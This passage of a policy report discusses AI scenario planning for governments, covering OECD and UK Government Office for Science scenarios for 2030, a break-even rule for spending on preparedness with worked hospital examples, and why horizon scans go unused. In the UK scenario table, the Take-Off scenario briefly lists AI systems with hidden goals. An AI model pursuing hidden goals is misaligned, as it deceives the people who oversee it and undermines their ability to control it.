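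Hobbs and colleagues gave no probabilities because they considered the future of AI too uncertain. They reported that the experts expected levels of performance matching the two middle scenarios, though every expert found a wide range of levels plausible. Nine interviews would be a poor basis for precise probabilities, but without even a rough probability range, a finance ministry can't tell whether the fastest scenario deserves 1% or 40% of its attention. A forecasting tournament with questions about the scenarios could have supplied that range.

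The scenarios contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Hobbs and colleagues had themselves received input from the safety report's writers. The assessment is a documented use of the scenarios, but it is not a government decision.

### The UK government's five AI scenarios

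The UK's scenarios also cover the effects of AI on jobs, security and international relations. The Government Office for Science wrote its first set in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. They identified five important and uncertain factors and gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which produced 32 combinations. The office removed those that made little sense, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five that were most varied and informative. They did not choose scenarios by likelihood, so the selection does not indicate which future is most probable.

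For the update published in June 2026, the office separated job losses from the adoption of AI, which made six uncertainties. Thirteen departments and other government bodies took part in workshops, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence. Sixteen outside experts reviewed the work or gave advice. The new set is:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks | Limited use and few job losses |
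| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Cheap, widely available AI, with widespread misuse |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | An economic boom and many new jobs |
| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Large job losses, with profits going mostly abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks | Rapid growth, an arms race and AI systems with hidden goals |

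The office made limited use of forecasts. It used METR's time horizons as one of many sources on how fast AI might improve, but it did not estimate how likely any scenario was. It also left any UK government response out of the scenarios so that departments could test their own policies. Take-Off therefore does not show what would happen after ministers had acted.

The scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider use. The office acknowledges that laws, costs or public distrust could keep use low even if AI becomes very capable. A department that sells or buys AI services should probably add that combination to its tests.

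The health department has adapted the scenarios. It assumed AI would be highly capable and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. For each, it examined the effects on patients, staff, equality, and the health and care systems. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others to check whether the scenarios were credible. This focus makes sense if the main question is how the health service should use advanced AI, but it leaves out the possibility that AI performs worse than expected after hospitals have spent heavily on it. Including Slow Burn would have helped to test that possibility.

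The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government used the earlier scenarios to test policies. In the published case study, the health department explains its method and aims but does not mention any policy it changed as a result.

The UK and OECD exercises are also not independent of each other. Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, was one of the UK's outside experts. The AI Security Institute helped produce the UK scenarios, and one of its staff was among the OECD's nine interviewees.

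### When does preparing pay?

A high rank shows that a panel considered an issue important. Whether to spend money on it also depends on how much the spending would help. Preparing pays when

p × L × r > C

where p is the probability of the event, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of the loss that preparation would avoid, and C is the cost of preparing.

Suppose a hospital group relies on one AI supplier to read its X-rays. A long failure would cost $50 million. A backup system would cost $3 million and avoid 40% of the loss, or $20 million. The expected saving is therefore greater than the cost if the probability of a failure is above 3/20, or 15%. If forecasters put that probability at 20%, the expected saving is $4 million, $1 million more than the backup costs.

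This calculation also shows how precise a forecast needs to be. A range of 18–30% is precise enough, because the backup is worthwhile at every probability in it, but a range of 10–25% is not, because it falls on both sides of the break-even probability. The estimate of r may be even less certain. If the backup would avoid only 30% of the loss, the break-even probability rises to 20% and the expected gain disappears. A plain forecast doesn't help estimate r, but a conditional question may.

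The same hospital group might have a list of AI risks with these two on it (all the figures are invented):

| | Attack on the power grid (ranked 1st) | Fake voice calls to payments staff (ranked 10th) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 10% |
| Loss to the group | $50 million | $20 million |
| Share of loss avoided | 5% | 80% |
| Cost of preparing | $3 million | $0.5 million |
| Expected saving | $0.5 million | $1.6 million |

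The group should prepare for the fake calls rather than the attack, even though the attack is twice as likely and would cost more. Even if the attack were certain, preparing for it would save only $2.5 million, which would not justify the spending. The ranking may still be right for the national government, which can do far more to protect the grid.

Because forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, a 13% forecast for a new AI capability might justify preparing when the threshold is 15%.

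### What if the decision can wait?

The break-even rule compares preparing now with never preparing. Often there is a third choice, which is to wait for more information.

Suppose the AI supplier cannot fail in the next year. By then, an indicator will have moved the probability of a later failure from 20% to 35% or 5%, with equal chances. At 35%, the backup would save $7 million on average, or $4 million after its cost. At 5%, it would save $1 million on average, which is less than it costs, so the group would not buy it. Waiting is therefore worth half of $4 million, or $2 million on average, compared with $1 million for buying now.

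Waiting is less attractive if late preparation works less well. If a rushed backup would avoid only 20% of the loss, the net gain at 35% falls to $0.5 million and waiting is worth $0.25 million on average, so the group should buy now. With these figures, waiting is better only if late preparation would avoid more than about 29% of the loss. The group could also pay a small amount now for the right to use a second supplier at short notice.

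An irreversible loss strengthens the case for acting early. If a long failure would force the hospital group to close for good, $50 million is too low a figure for L, because it leaves out the care that patients would lose afterwards. If L is $100 million, the break-even probability falls to 7.5%. A planner should also be less willing to wait if the event could happen before the indicator gives any warning. Spending that the group could never recover weakens the case for acting early, because the group would lose more money if preparing turned out to be a mistake.

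### Why do scans go unused?

The UK's Day Review examined the government's horizon scanning in 2013. It recommended that scanners look beyond the current parliament, focus on specific areas instead of broad topics, draw on universities, industry and foreign governments, and write shorter reports that senior officials would read. Its most important recommendation was that the people who make strategic decisions champion the scans. Departments have since coordinated their scanning more closely, though it is unclear how fully they carried out the recommendations.

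Garnett and colleagues summarise the problems found by the Day Review and by reviews of the network shared by Australian and New Zealand agencies. Scans did not fit the timing and priorities of decisions, officials struggled to engage with uncertain futures, and scanners seldom showed how anyone could use their results.

Unclear ownership makes all this worse. If a scan identifies a risk that concerns the health, education and finance ministries, each may reasonably expect another to deal with it. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, sits on the steering committee of the foresight unit Policy Horizons. SOIF's *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021) reports that the unit has survived several changes of government. The unit also trains civil servants and discusses its findings with them, but ministries'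 engagement with it remains mixed, so a link to the centre of government is not enough by itself.

The School of International Futures (SOIF) advises foresight teams to involve policymakers and help them with short-term work as well as long-term questions. Officials who have received useful help with a current problem are more likely to read a report about 2035. SOIF based this advice on a literature review, a practitioners' workshop, interviews covering eight countries, and its own work for organisations such as the UN. This is informed professional judgement, and it doesn't show that teams following the advice have more influence than others. The OECD's guide to technology scanning recommends stronger standards and more international collaboration.

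No official has to respond to a scan that nobody in government asked for. The annual conservation scan is one example, though it has helped inform planning at the UK's Natural Environment Research Council. Organisers can recruit likely users at the start or, as Sutherland and colleagues did, ask organisations afterwards what they would do about each issue. Their exercise led organisations to expect to take more action, but this is weaker evidence of a scan's effect than changed budgets would be.

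Thin evidence also gives officials reason to hesitate. Garnett and colleagues tried to deal with this through a "weight of evidence" approach, comparing several kinds of evidence for an issue and judging how strongly each supported it. A trade report, a laboratory result and an expert's explanation may be persuasive together even if none would be alone.

A plan that concentrates on the obvious trend can miss other risks. Toronto, for example, planned to plant more trees to replace those that hotter weather would kill, but it made no contingency plans for the extra storm damage that a hotter climate could also bring. The approach should make scans easier to defend, but this account comes from its developers, who had no comparison group.

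Even when a government acts on an issue, a scan's influence is hard to trace. Ministers combine advice from many sources, rarely record which one mattered, and may take years to decide. Tracing influence is easier inside a single organisation, where staff can match each warning to a later action. A department could improve the evidence with little effort by recording what it planned to do before it received a scan, what it changed afterwards and why.

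### Yearly plans in a field that moves monthly

AI can change a great deal between annual reviews. The Government Office for Science cites METR figures on the length of software task that leading models could complete in about half of attempts. That length rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. At that rate, it would grow about 15-fold between one annual review and the next.

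Scenarios for 2030 can also become dated within months. Hobbs and colleagues used information available up to October 2025 and put the best score on FrontierMath at 20%. By September 2026 the best score had reached 94%, so progress can no longer stall at the level they described, at least in mathematics. In the two slowest scenarios from the UK's Government Office for Science, AI in 2030 is still poor at producing novel insights. Less than three months after the office published the scenarios, OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem.

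RAND's researchers argue that annual assessments will be too slow if AI with transformative abilities arrives in the late 2020s. They recommend following several indicators in real time, such as time horizons, scores on private tests and researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them. Using several makes it less likely that one flawed test will mislead planners. A planning team also needs to agree which changes are large enough to matter, because reacting to every new score could keep it from finishing a plan.

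The UK's experience suggests that scenarios need more frequent revision than the uncertainties behind them. When the Government Office for Science revisited its 2023 scenarios, it rewrote all of them but kept the main uncertainties almost unchanged. A planning team could therefore keep its framework of uncertainties for several years and update the scenarios whenever a trigger occurs, without waiting for the annual review.
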